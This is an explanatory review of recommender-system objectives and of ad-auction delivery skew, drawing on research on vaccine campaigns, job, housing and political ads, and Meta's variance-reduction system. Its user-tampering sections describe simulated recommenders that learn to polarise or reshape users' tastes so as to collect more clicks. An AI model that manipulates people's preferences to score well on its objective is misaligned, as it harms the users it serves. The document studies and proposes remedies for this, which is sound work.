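A better theory of preference might answer the charge of incoherence, but it would make the practical problem harder. Many philosophers who tie welfare to preferences count only the preferences people would have if they were well informed and had thought carefully. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly adopt part of this view by counting only what the considered self wants, so the charge does not apply to all research on recommenders. The practical difficulty is that platforms record what people do, not what they would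 want if they knew more. Khosrowi and Beck themselves propose a research programme to give recommenders a sound basis in the theory of welfare, which suggests they think such a basis is missing but possible.

A more practical reply is that a shop or film service has to put its items in some order, and personalised rankings seem to serve people better than a list of bestsellers. This is persuasive for films, where mistakes do little harm and viewers soon notice them, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Economists usually estimate shoppers' gains from their choices, and the Netflix study relies on plays and ratings, so both kinds of evidence rest on some of the assumptions that Khosrowi and Beck dispute. Evidence that didn't depend on choices, such as how people feel after weeks with or without a recommender, would answer the objection better.

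Others would keep welfare as the goal and pursue it more directly. In *Machine Learning Should Maximize Welfare, Not (Only) Accuracy*, Rosenfeld and Xu (2025) argue that the whole field should adopt social welfare as a guiding principle, drawing on the economics of dividing limited resources among self-interested people. Under Uğurel and Yabe's rule for trips and activities, the system recommends something only if the probability that its benefit exceeds the time and money it requires is above a set threshold. Otherwise, the system can recommend nothing. An engagement-driven feed has no such option, because it always has another item to show.

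Both proposals still require someone to decide what counts as a benefit, and the first also requires a way to add up benefits to different people. Formal voting methods can combine preferences, but Stray and colleagues warn that people may misstate what they want to influence the result, and that designers still have to make the important moral choices.

For news, even a perfect measure of each reader's preferences would be incomplete, because people value an informed public partly for the sake of others, who have to live with the results of an election or an epidemic. A resident may reasonably find the town's flood-defence budget boring and prefer never to read about it, but a feed that satisfied this preference would leave the neighbours with a less informed voter. Community Notes shows corrections to people who might rather not see them, so the case for showing them has to rest on something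 other than satisfying each reader's preferences.

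## Objectives that can be met by changing the user

A recommender can get more clicks by predicting better what users want, or by changing what they want. The second method works if some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content suits them or because people who have them click more reliably. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) calls it "user tampering" and traces the concern to the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

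Reusing an objective can make changes to users more serious. If a shop's recommender turned casual walkers into keen hikers, it would sell more boots, and few people would object. The same objective applied to news could reward a recommender for turning casual readers into partisans.

### How shifting a taste can pay

The argument treats the user's taste as a state that recommendations alter. The chance of a click depends on the taste and the item, and the item also affects the next taste:

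total clicks = Σ P(click | taste at step t, item at step t)

taste at step t + 1 = f(taste at step t, item at step t)

A system that maximises only the next click takes the user's tastes as given, but one that maximises total clicks over time can also choose items for their effect on later tastes.

In an invented example, a feed offers general news and partisan commentary. A user's click rate on general news stays at 30%. Their click rate on partisan posts starts at 10%, but each one shown permanently raises it by ten percentage points, up to 50%.

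| Number of recommendations | Expected clicks, all general news | Expected clicks, all partisan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 30 | 49 |

Over 100 recommendations, the best policy begins with posts that the user mostly ignores, because they create the taste that later pays off.

A system that optimized only for the next click would start by showing general news, which would not change the user's taste. But if the user happened to see three partisan posts, their click rate on such posts would reach 40%, and the system would then show only partisan posts. This would shift the user's taste further, even though the system gave no weight to future clicks.

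### Simulations in which systems learn to shift users

Kasirzadeh and Evans used Q-learning to train a recommender on simulated users. Q-learning is a form of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to maximise its total reward over many steps. The recommender made 30 recommendations to each user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. A "moderate left" user, for example, initially clicked on 30% of left-wing posts, 25% of centrist posts and 10% of right-wing posts. They assumed that each post from the other side made users more likely to click on posts from their own, up to a limit of 75%. This assumption drew on research in which exposure to opposing views made some people more polarised.

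The recommender spent roughly the first quarter of a session identifying which side the user was on. In the second quarter it mostly showed posts from the opposing side, which got few clicks. In the second half it showed posts from the user's own side, which now got many more clicks. It did not do this to centrists, whom it could not polarise. It used the same strategy on types of user absent from its training.

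A much cruder policy got a similar number of clicks. It recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stayed with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the manipulative policy when a mostly harmless one was about as good. The result also suggests that, at least in this setting, a company would lose few clicks by ruling out manipulation.

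A system can learn to exploit its effects on users even when its designers train it only on immediate results. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study changes that an algorithm causes in its own inputs, such as its users' interests. They call an incentive to cause such changes "hidden" if the learner does not act on it, and warn that changing the training method can reveal the incentive, so that the learner starts to act on it.

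Krueger and colleagues used a game that a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but loses a full point in the next. A learner that ignores the future should therefore defect, and with ordinary training it did. They then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, learners often cooperated. Each learner still ignored the future, but the selection process favoured those whose earlier moves had improved their later scores.

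"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" reports a similar effect in a simulated news service, where showing users a topic always increased their interest in it. Population-based training raised accuracy faster than training without it, but also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weak systems could pass a safety test that stronger ones would fail.

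Companies may create a similar selection process when they compare versions of a feed over several months and keep the best one. If each version serves the same users throughout, it benefits from any change it has made in them. This is an inference from the simulation, and it would apply even to feeds that predict only the next click.

An engagement objective can also favour keeping users dissatisfied. *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) simulated a network of people who either cooperate with their neighbours or cheat them, and who tend to copy neighbours who do better. People connected to a cheat may ask the recommender for a new neighbour, and these replacements count as engagement. Recommending cheats produced the most replacements and recommending cooperators the fewest, because people with cooperative neighbours have no reason to ask for a new one. Recommenders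 trained to maximise engagement generally left this society worse off than ones trained to maximise cooperation. Competition between recommenders generally produced better results than either engagement maximisers or no recommender.

The researchers built the effects on users into all these simulations. The results therefore show what a system can learn through training, but provide little evidence of how strongly real feeds change people.

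### Which kind of system platforms use

Recommenders have traditionally had a short horizon, aiming to satisfy the user's current desires. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) described reinforcement learning for long-term engagement as a growing trend, with notable work at YouTube and Meta.

Recent designs include both short-horizon and long-horizon systems. The code X published in 2026 is short-horizon as published, because it predicts immediate responses such as likes and replies. Yan and Li's 2026 system rewards a model for each list it produces, which is still far from rewarding it for months of use. By contrast, a 2023 paper describes using reinforcement learning to increase user retention on a short-video service of "billion scale". These examples don't show how much of what people see in 2026 comes from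 systems that plan over weeks or months, and platforms other than X reveal much less about their feeds.

### Shortening the horizon

Training a system only on immediate responses can remove some incentives to change users. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. The system loses 100 points for showing him the first one, but doing so turns him into a believer, and the system gains 100 points for each later one. Its total becomes positive only with the third, so a system whose horizon ends before then gains nothing by showing the first.

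They also prove a more general result for a simplified user with two possible tastes, who can move from the first to the second but not back. If the second taste allows a higher average reward, a system that looks far enough ahead will always move the user to it.

Clickbait, by contrast, increases clicks now but reduces trust later, so a system with a short horizon will use it, while one with a longer horizon may learn to avoid it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. No single horizon removes every harmful incentive, and a short one also prevents a system from learning to help users in ways that take time, such as teaching them a difficult subject.

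### Penalising changes in taste

Before launching a new recommender, a company could instead estimate how it would change users. Carroll and colleagues (2022) train a model on past recommendations and choices to infer users' tastes and predict how those tastes would develop under a different recommender. They then penalise the recommender for causing changes in taste that depart from those they consider "safe".

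They use two standards of safety, the user's initial taste and the taste the user would develop if the recommendations were random, which they call the natural shift. For each standard, they calculate how much a user with that taste would value the items the recommender led the real user to choose. The table gives average totals from simulations in which they knew the users' true tastes.

| Recommender | Value by current taste | Value by initial taste | Value by "natural" taste |
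|---|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Reinforcement learning produced the most engagement, but its recommendations would have had slightly negative value to users with their original tastes. The penalty reversed this but reduced engagement by about 30%, which a business would probably consider a significant loss.

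The method requires an assumption about how tastes lead to choices, because a company can observe only the choices. It still worked fairly well when this assumption was slightly wrong. The penalised recommender did almost as well when the researchers trained it on predicted users instead of the true simulated ones. But the unpenalised system looked considerably safer on predicted users than it was, although it still ranked below the penalised one. Nobody can check such predictions directly against real people's tastes.

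### Removing the reward for changing users

A penalty on change discourages it whatever the cause. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove only the system's incentive to cause change. They divide the world into ordinary parts, which a system may try to influence, and "delicate" parts, which are hard to write a good reward for and easy to damage deliberately. They treat users' preferences as delicate and users' loyalty to the service as ordinary.

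The method has four steps:

1. Draw a causal diagram of how recommendations affect preferences, loyalty and clicks.
2. Choose a default policy, such as recommending at random.
3. Simulate how preferences would develop under the default.
4. Train the recommender on the clicks it would get from users with those simulated preferences.

In the example of general and partisan news, suppose the default is to show general news. The simulated user then never acquires a taste for partisan posts, so each one is worth only 0.1 clicks however many the system shows, and the system gains nothing by creating the taste. If the real user became a partisan for some other reason, the system could take the new taste as its starting point and show partisan posts.

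Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this flexibility with a robot whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short path beside a river. An ordinary system pushes the person into the river, while their system takes the long way round. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short path.

The approach requires designers to observe preferences, at least partly, and to decide which parts of a person's life count as delicate. They also need a reliable simulation, because experiments on users cannot identify the required effects beyond a single step without further assumptions. Kasirzadeh and Evans add that a fixed model of preferences can become outdated. If the system kept scoring posts by the old model, someone who independently developed an interest in politics would still see few political posts.

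Even a perfect implementation removes only the incentive to change users' preferences. Safety also requires those preferences to be "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing them rarely do harm. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, where it slowed the change in interests without noticeably reducing accuracy. Interests still drifted, and did so somewhat even with random recommendations, because the simulated users always came to like what they saw.

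Krueger and colleagues had proposed rotating recommenders among different groups of users, so that no recommender could benefit from changes it had made to its users. This worked in their simple games but failed in the news simulation. Farquhar and colleagues found that rotation slowed learning at first but later improved accuracy, and the greater accuracy caused more drift.

### The missing neutral baseline

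Penalties and path-specific objectives must both specify what users would have preferred without the system's influence. Initial preferences are easy to define, but an earlier feed may have shaped them, and holding people to them would count every later change of mind as damage. Random recommendations aren't neutral either. In the 2022 simulation, users who received them drifted toward the opposite end of the range from users of the trained recommenders. The ideal baseline in that study was how preferences would develop in someone able to see and consider all available content, but nobody can do that, so there is no data on it.

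Removing the recommender would not solve this, because people would get their news from television, friends or a chronological feed, which also influence them. Some systems, such as tutoring programs and therapy chatbots, are meant to change the user.

In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for systems whose users can change, and find a weakness in each.

| Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
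|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | Rewards creating users who are easier to please |
| The user's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| The user's at the start | Can lock in old preferences or make the later user miserable |
| The user's as it would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that development |
| The user's at each moment, if the system leaves preferences as they would have been | May allow almost no action |
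| The user's now, ignoring the future | Still allows clickbait |
| An ideal user's, as chosen by the designers | Requires designers to decide which preferences are correct |
| Every possible version of the user's, none of which may be worse off | Often allows only doing nothing |

Reinforcement learning from clicks corresponds most closely to the first row. Serving only the user's initial preferences can also go wrong. The paper's example is Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that follows his original wish pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

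The example of general and partisan news has the same ambiguity. 100 partisan posts are worth 10 clicks by the user's original taste and 50 by the final taste. General news is worth 30 either way. The original user would therefore reject the partisan feed, while the final user would choose it, and more click data cannot determine which of them the system should serve.

Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose wishes change without a complete theory of how to do it. For a feed, this might mean ruling out changes to users that nearly everyone would object to and leaving the rest open to debate. That would be workable, but someone would still have to make contested decisions about political content.

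### Experiments on whether recommendations change opinions

The theory depends partly on how easily real people change. The most direct recent test is *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, PNAS, 2025). It consisted of four experiments with about 9,000 participants, according to *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, a summary by the University of Pennsylvania's Computational Social Science Lab.

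The researchers built a website resembling YouTube with real videos about gun control and the minimum wage. In the first three experiments, liberals started with a liberal video and conservatives with a conservative one, while moderates got one or the other at random. After each video, participants chose the next one from four recommendations. The researchers randomly assigned them to a slanted system, which mostly offered videos on the same side as the last one watched, or a balanced system, which offered equal numbers from each side. In the fourth experiment, participants watched fixed sequences of increasingly extreme videos. Participants watched for 23 minutes on average and then answered questions about their views.

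The slanted recommendations had no detectable polarising effect overall, although conservatives moved slightly to the right. People tended to choose videos that matched their existing views, whichever system they used. *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the research, covered three experiments with 7,851 participants. In those experiments, the choice of system affected which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but their policy attitudes changed little.

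Andrew Guess, one of the researchers, said in *Research Record* that the results rule out even modest short-term effects on opinion (Pavlak, 2025). The results leave open effects of long exposure and effects on small, vulnerable groups. A slight shift like the one seen among conservatives could matter if it accumulated over years, but it could also fade within days.

The experiments also leave much of the theory about user tampering untested. The slanted system followed a fixed rule and did not learn which sequence of videos would change a particular person. The researchers only compared the two systems, so they would have missed any effect that both had. They also measured opinions on policy, but a change in viewing habits alone could help a recommender meet its objective. A person might start to prefer angry videos about gun control without changing their view of gun control.

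The experiments during the 2020 election extended the evidence to three months and found no significant effect of feed ranking on polarisation. Audits of YouTube since 2019 have also found little evidence that its recommendations radicalise ordinary viewers. These findings make large, rapid effects on most people's politics unlikely, but they are weaker evidence about the gradual changes in viewing preferences that the simulations describe.

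### Whether this is an alignment problem

In AI safety, the alignment problem is how to make systems pursue what people actually want. Vendrov and Nixon argue in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, that recommenders are an important present-day case. They say huge resources go into metrics only weakly related to what users care about. They also expect work on recommenders to help with more advanced AI, because both need methods for learning what people value, and recommenders provide feedback from billions of people.

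Vendrov and Nixon originally blamed recommenders for addiction, damaged relationships and political radicalisation. In a 2021 update to their post, prompted by a reader's comment, they conceded that the evidence for such harms was "quite weak and speculative", but said that their main argument did not depend on it. They had estimated the loss to users at a million years of healthy life annually, based on a guess that better-aligned systems would improve people's time on the platforms by 1%. They call their analysis very speculative.

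Other participants in online discussions of AI safety object that most recommenders don't plan. They say it is misleading to say a system manipulates people if it merely predicts clicks and their tastes change as a by-product. They add that television schedules also change tastes, and nobody calls that an alignment problem.

This objection is strong against the claim that today's feeds plan to change their users, but weaker against the broader claim that their objectives are misspecified. Krueger and colleagues show that selection among short-sighted systems can produce behaviour that looks like planning, and clickbait harms users without any planning. The objection also doesn't apply to recommenders trained by reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement, because their training rewards whatever raises later engagement, including changes in users.

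Whether a change is a by-product still matters for choosing a remedy. If a feed changes users' tastes because its training rewards doing so, a path-specific objective could remove that incentive. If tastes change because people come to like whatever they often see, removing the incentive will achieve little, and the platform has to decide what to show them.

Kasirzadeh and Evans' definition suggests a way to tell the two apart. A recommender exploits user tampering if it would have learned to recommend something different in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences. A company could train one recommender on simulated users whose tastes respond to what they see and another on simulated users whose tastes don't, and compare their recommendations. The result would be only as reliable as the simulation, but more informative than arguing about whether the recommender has intentions.

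## Advertising systems used to spread public messages

Health agencies buy ads on Facebook and Google to persuade people to get vaccinated, and political parties buy them to win votes. Both use advertising systems that were built for shops, and the method for selecting who sees an ad is the same as it is for a shop's ads.

### How an ad auction works

An ad auction is the automatic contest that decides which ad a person sees. Facebook's works roughly like this:

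1. The advertiser supplies an ad, a budget, a target audience and a goal. The goal may be reach (as many people as possible), traffic (clicks) or conversions (sales or other actions on the advertiser's website).
2. When a member of that audience opens Facebook, the platform gathers all the ads that are competing for that person.
3. It estimates how likely the person is to take the action each advertiser wants.
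4. It usually sets the bids itself, spending each advertiser's budget on the advertiser's behalf.
5. It calculates a total value for each ad and shows the one with the highest.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

According to Meta's *Bidding overview*, the calculation is meant to let advertisers win only when they are likely to get the result they chose. The quality score partly reflects how often people hide the ad. In documentation quoted in *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019), Facebook also described the score as an estimate of how interesting a particular user would find the ad, and said that more relevant ads cost less to deliver.

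This suits a shoe shop, because the people most likely to click on a shoe ad are probably among the most likely to buy shoes. A health agency has more reason to worry, because the people most likely to click on a vaccination ad may have already decided to get vaccinated.

### A health message that reaches people who already agree

Suppose an agency will pay up to $1 per click for a vaccination ad. Half its audience is willing to be vaccinated and half is hesitant. The ad competes with a shoe ad that has a total value of $0.020 for each person. The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the winner pays only the lowest bid that would have won.

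| | Willing | Hesitant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 3% | 1% |
| Bid × chance of a click | $0.030 | $0.010 |
| Quality score | $0.010 | $0.002 |
| Total value | $0.040 | $0.012 |
| Result against the shoe ad | Wins | Loses |
| Lowest winning bid per click | $0.33 | $1.80 |
| Cost of 1,000 showings at that bid | $10 | $18 |

The agency set no preference between the two groups, but only willing people see its ad. Spending $1,000 on them gets 100,000 showings and 3,000 clicks. To reach hesitant people, the agency would have to raise its bid, and the same $1,000 would then get about 55,600 showings and 556 clicks.

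Suppose the ad persuades one in 200 of the hesitant people who see it, and each sees it once. The second campaign then persuades about 278 people. The first persuades nobody, because its audience already agreed, but the agency's report on clicks would still show it doing more than five times as well.

The first campaign might still be useful, because willing people may not know where to get vaccinated. An ad that tells them could lead to more vaccinations than one that tries to change hesitant people's minds. Clicks are therefore a better proxy for success when a campaign gives practical information than when it tries to persuade.

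### Vaccine campaigns on Facebook and Instagram

*Digital public health interventions at scale* (Athey, Grabarz and colleagues, 2023) is the largest study of such campaigns. It pooled 819 randomised experiments that 174 public health organisations ran on Facebook and Instagram between December 2020 and November 2021. The campaigns cost $39.4 million and reached 2.1 billion people. In each experiment, Meta showed the ads to some users, withheld them from others, and then asked a sample of both groups a question about COVID-19 vaccines.

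On average, the ads raised the share of favourable answers by 0.55 percentage points, from a baseline of 55.7%. Applied to everyone the campaigns reached, this comes to about 11.6 million people, at $3.41 each. The effect varied with the question:

| What the survey asked about | Effect (percentage points) | Cost per person influenced |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing where to get a vaccine | +1.23 | $0.77 |
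| Approval of vaccination among people they value | +0.81 | $1.00 |
| Safety of the vaccine | +0.62 | $3.20 |
| Importance of the vaccine | +0.43 | $2.41 |
| Willingness to get vaccinated | +0.10 (not significant) | $17.14 |

The ads improved people's knowledge of where to go more than their willingness to go. This may be because the ads mostly reached people who were already sympathetic, but the study did not test that explanation. Facts may also be easier to convey than attitudes are to change. Only 40 of the experiments measured willingness, too few to rule out a small effect.

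The study also gives a cost of $5.68 per additional vaccination, which is much less certain because the researchers had no data on who got vaccinated. Across US counties, each additional favourable answer was associated with about 0.6 additional vaccinations, so they divided $3.41 by 0.6. This assumes that people whose answers changed because of an ad behave like people who would have given those answers anyway, which may not be true of someone who has just learned the address of a clinic.

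A YouTube experiment that Athey and colleagues cite provides better evidence of low costs. It randomised ads by location and estimated a cost of about $1 per additional vaccination, compared with estimates of $49 and $68 for a vaccine lottery in Ohio.

The vaccine ads improved survey answers by about 1% of the baseline. An earlier analysis of 2,892 commercial campaigns, using similar surveys, found that ads raised people's stated intention to buy by about 10% of the baseline. Advertising therefore seems much less effective at changing beliefs about vaccines than at selling products. Vaccine ads can still be worth the money because they are cheap and reach so many people.

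Individual agencies could learn little from their own tests. Only 99 of the 819 experiments found an effect at the 10% significance level, and chance alone would produce about 82. An agency that expanded whichever campaign did best in its test would often have been choosing at random. Meta, which had a stake in the findings, employed one of the researchers and paid another to work on the project.

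### Messages from doctors and nurses about holiday travel

Breza, Stanford and colleagues (2021) measured behaviour directly in *Effects of a large-scale social media advertising campaign on holiday travel*. Before Thanksgiving and Christmas in 2020, doctors and nurses used their phones to record 20-second videos asking people to stay at home. The researchers paid to show the videos on Facebook in 13 US states, reaching about 12 million people before Thanksgiving and 23 million before Christmas. They chose reach instead of clicks as the campaign's goal.

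They randomised places instead of people. In half of 820 counties, about three-quarters of postal areas received the ads, and in the other half about one-quarter did. They measured the results using location data from Facebook users' phones and infections recorded by state health authorities, neither of which required anyone to respond to the ads.

In the three days before each holiday, people in the counties with more ads cut their travel distance by about one percentage point more than people in the other counties. In the two weeks starting five days after the holiday, postal areas that received the ads had 3.5% fewer new infections than those that did not (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.2%). The share of people who left home on the holiday itself did not change.

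Infections fell even though people were as likely as before to go out. Breza and colleagues suggest that meeting people nearby, or outdoors, may carry less risk than mixing with households from far away. The evidence is stronger for Christmas than for Thanksgiving, when the fall in infections was not statistically significant on its own. Still, the random choice of places makes the study better evidence of a public benefit than any count of clicks.

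Viewing figures would have been a misleading measure of the campaign. People watched at least three seconds of the video about 12% to 13% of the times it appeared, and at least 15 seconds less than 2% of the time. An agency that counted only people who heard most of the message might have cancelled the campaign.

### The Redirect Method

The Redirect Method uses search advertising to reach people who may be drawn to violent extremism. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, developed it with partners including the company Moonshot CVE. When someone searched for slogans or material associated with the Islamic State, they saw an ad that looked like a relevant result. The ad linked to a playlist of existing videos, including testimony from defectors and criticism by clerics, that undermined the group's claims.

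Click prediction suits this purpose better than it suits vaccine persuasion. People who use the search terms are already interested in the subject, and those most eager to click may be the campaign's most important audience. As in ordinary advertising, the method finds interested people, but it then shows them material that counters what they were looking for.

Jigsaw reported that 320,906 people watched about half a million minutes of its 116 videos during an eight-week pilot, or roughly a minute and a half per person. The pilot measured clicks and viewing time, not whether anyone became less likely to join the Islamic State. Some viewers were presumably journalists, students or opponents of the group. The research organisation RAND also relied on this kind of data in its 2018 evaluation of later American campaigns, and could not establish whether the videos changed anyone's views. Without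 evidence of such changes, nobody can calculate the cost of dissuading one person.

### Skewed delivery of job and housing ads

The vaccination ad example depends on the platform favouring some members of an audience over others. Ali and colleagues tested whether this happens by buying ads on Facebook. They targeted the ads in each comparison at the same audience and ran them at the same time, so any differences in who saw them had to come from the ads or the platform. They chose clicks as the objective for most of the ads.

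Facebook showed researchers' ads for lumber industry jobs to an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. Their ads for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% female, and their ads for taxi jobs reached one that was 75% Black. The racial make-up of audiences also varied among their housing ads. Facebook does not report race, so the researchers used North Carolina voter records to build audiences so that a person's region indicated their race.

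To test whether users' reactions caused the skew in who saw the ads, researchers made the ads' images about 98% transparent. People saw a blank white square, but software could still read the picture. Ads with invisible pictures stereotypically associated with men still reached a significantly different audience from ads with invisible pictures stereotypically associated with women. Facebook's system was therefore using the picture alone to predict who would be interested, before users could react to it.

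Price can also skew delivery. When the researchers ran one ad with different daily budgets, men made up more than 55% of the audience at the lowest budgets and less than 45% at the highest. This is probably because other advertisers compete harder for women, so an advertiser with a small budget loses more of those auctions. A small charity could therefore miss many of the women it wanted to reach, even if the system predicted equal interest from everyone.

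These results concern the researchers' own ads and don't show how skewed job ads are in general. A business may welcome some skew, because showing ads to uninterested people wastes money. But US law prohibits discrimination in job and housing ads, and an agency may have a duty to offer public services to everyone.

### A government campaign with two goals

Corpus and Koenecke (2026) show in *Into the Unknown* how much the chosen goal can matter. They worked with a US state agency that was using Google search ads to tell people about grants and advice for small businesses. Women had historically owned fewer of the state's businesses, and the agency wanted men and women to see the ads equally often.

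The agency's marketing contractor had set up two campaigns that were identical except for the goal. One maximised clicks on the ad, and the other maximised conversions, which the agency defined as a second click, on a useful link within its website. Over 31 weeks in 2024, men accounted for 55.0% of the showings in the first campaign and 48.6% in the second, counting only users whose gender Google had inferred. The first campaign was consistently shown more to men, while the second had no consistent skew toward either gender.

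Men were more likely to click on the ad, but women were slightly more likely to see it and go on to use the site. A system optimizing for clicks would therefore show the ad to more men. Corpus and Koenecke offer this as a hypothesis because they could not inspect Google's auction. If they are right, the agency could remove most of the skew by choosing a goal closer to its purpose.

### The price of reaching the other party's voters

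Political campaigns face a similar problem when they try to reach people who disagree with them. For *Ad Delivery Algorithms*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) spent about $13,700 on Facebook ads, most of them copied from the campaigns of Bernie Sanders, a left-wing candidate for the Democratic nomination, and Donald Trump. In the first test, they targeted roughly equal numbers of registered Democrats and Republicans and set the ads to win clicks. Democrats made up almost 70% of the people shown the Sanders ad, less than 40% for the Trump ad, and 47% for a neutral ad encouraging people to vote.

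A campaign that wants to persuade opponents could choose reach as its goal. The researchers therefore ran ads with that goal for a week, and limited how often each person could see them so that Facebook would have to show them across the whole audience. They aimed the ads at users whom Facebook had classified as liberal or conservative and who had shown interest in one of the candidates. By the end, reaching 1,000 liberals had cost $21 with the Sanders ad and more than $40 with the Trump ad. Across the experiment, reaching users with an ad for the opposing candidate cost two to four times as much as reaching them with an ad for the candidate they favoured.

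The cost also rose as the campaign went on. The Sanders ad reached its first 1,000 conservatives for about $10, but once it had reached 10,000, the next 1,000 cost about $37. The equivalent costs for liberals were $5 and $15. A campaign with a small budget would therefore reach mainly the people whom Facebook considered most receptive.

In another test, the researchers made three ads that looked identical to users and sent everyone who clicked to the same page about registering to vote. But Facebook's software found a copy of the Sanders site, the Trump site or a neutral site behind the link, depending on the ad. Reaching conservatives cost 1.5 times as much when the software found the Sanders site as when it found the Trump site. Users saw the same ad in every case, so their reactions could not explain the difference.

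The skew did not appear among people who had donated to political campaigns, perhaps because Facebook knew too little about them. It was also weaker in larger audiences. The researchers' ads were small, but so are most political ads, 82% of which cost less than $100 according to research they cite.

Reaching more opponents may not be good for politics. Ali and colleagues mention research in which messages from politicians on the other side made people more partisan. A party may also prefer to mobilise its supporters. The stronger objection to the price difference is that the platform imposes it on campaigns that have explicitly asked to reach everyone, and does not tell them. Facebook's reports broke audiences down by age, gender and place but not by political leaning.

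### Climate ads and the 2024 European elections

Climate advertising shows similar patterns. In *The Facebook Algorithm's Active Role in Climate Advertisement Delivery*, Sankaranarayanan, Hemberg and colleagues (2024) combined an observational study with a controlled one and found that Facebook's algorithm significantly affected which US states, genders and age groups saw ads. Their earlier workshop paper, *Is the Facebook Ad Algorithm a Climate Discourse Influencer?*, traced part of the skew to the ad's image and found that Facebook did not always deliver ads to the audience they had requested.

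The largest recent study, *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (Bär, Corso and colleagues, 2026), analysed more than 110,000 ads that parties and candidates ran on Facebook and Instagram in 25 countries before the 2024 European Parliament elections. None of the ads targeted men or women specifically. The study measured the percentage of viewers who were men minus the percentage who were women. After accounting for country, timing, age targeting, and the tone and images of the ads, it found that this gap was 6.2 points higher for populist parties than for others. Compared with centrist parties, the gap was 7.0 points higher for far-right parties and 7.4 points lower for far-left ones.

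The average gap of 6.2 points is fairly small. If a comparable ad from another party reached equal numbers of men and women, the far-right ad's audience would be about 53% male. The differences between countries were much larger. In Sweden, men accounted for 71% of the views of far-right ads.

Bär and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot prove the delivery system caused the difference. They knew which ages and genders the parties had targeted but not which interests or places, and a party that aimed its ads at people interested in hunting or motorsport would reach mostly men even if Meta's system did not skew delivery toward them. Ali and colleagues' experiments rule out that explanation but cover far fewer ads. Together, the two kinds of study make it likely that delivery contributed to the gap in 2024, but they do not show how much.

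### Why comparing two ads can mislead

Skewed delivery also makes it harder to find out which message works. Platforms offer advertisers A/B tests, which run two versions of an ad and report which did better. A proper experiment would assign people to the versions at random. On Facebook, the delivery system still selects people by their estimated suitability for each ad, so the two versions can reach different audiences. Zhang concludes in a master's thesis that experiments on Facebook do not follow traditional random assignment, which makes their results harder to interpret.

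Suppose an agency tests two vaccination ads, one with a picture of a baby and one with a picture of a doctor. Parents click on the baby ad 3% of the time and on the doctor ad 4% of the time. Other people click on the baby ad 1% of the time and on the doctor ad 1.5% of the time. If the system shows the baby ad to an audience that is 90% parents and the doctor ad to one that is 30% parents, the overall click rates are 2.8% for the baby ad and 2.25% for the doctor ad. The agency would then choose the baby ad, even though both groups click on the doctor ad more often.

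The same problem affects research on persuasion. One well-known experiment reported that Facebook ads matched to people's personalities got more clicks and sales than unmatched ones. Other researchers objected that Facebook's optimisation could have influenced the comparison.

The vaccine experiments largely avoided this problem because they compared an ad with no ad. The system first selected a person, then randomly assigned that person to see the ad or not. One weakness was that people who scrolled past the ad did not receive the survey, while nobody in the no-ad group could be excluded for that reason. Athey and colleagues found that the two groups had similar observable characteristics. Breza and colleagues avoided the problem entirely by randomising places.

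### What it costs to correct the skew

Meta has built a system to reduce skew in some ads. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice over housing ads, it introduced the Variance Reduction System, which compares the people who have seen an ad with those who could have seen it:

variance = ½ × Σ |group's share of the eligible audience − group's share of the showings|

If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience but men receive 40% of the showings, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. The system then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for particular people to bring each group's share of the showings closer to its share of the eligible audience. Meta later voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads.

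Imana and colleagues tested the system with 36 pairs of ads, running each ad once with the system and once without. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. But with the system, the ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and cost 12% more per person reached. For a hair product ad that would normally reach mostly Black women, the system reduced the number of people reached in both of the groups compared in four of six tests, so it made delivery more equal partly by showing the ad to fewer people.

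The settlement's measure is also flawed because it counts showings instead of people. An ad that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times would count as balanced. The objective that regulators and Meta agreed on as a remedy is therefore itself misspecified.

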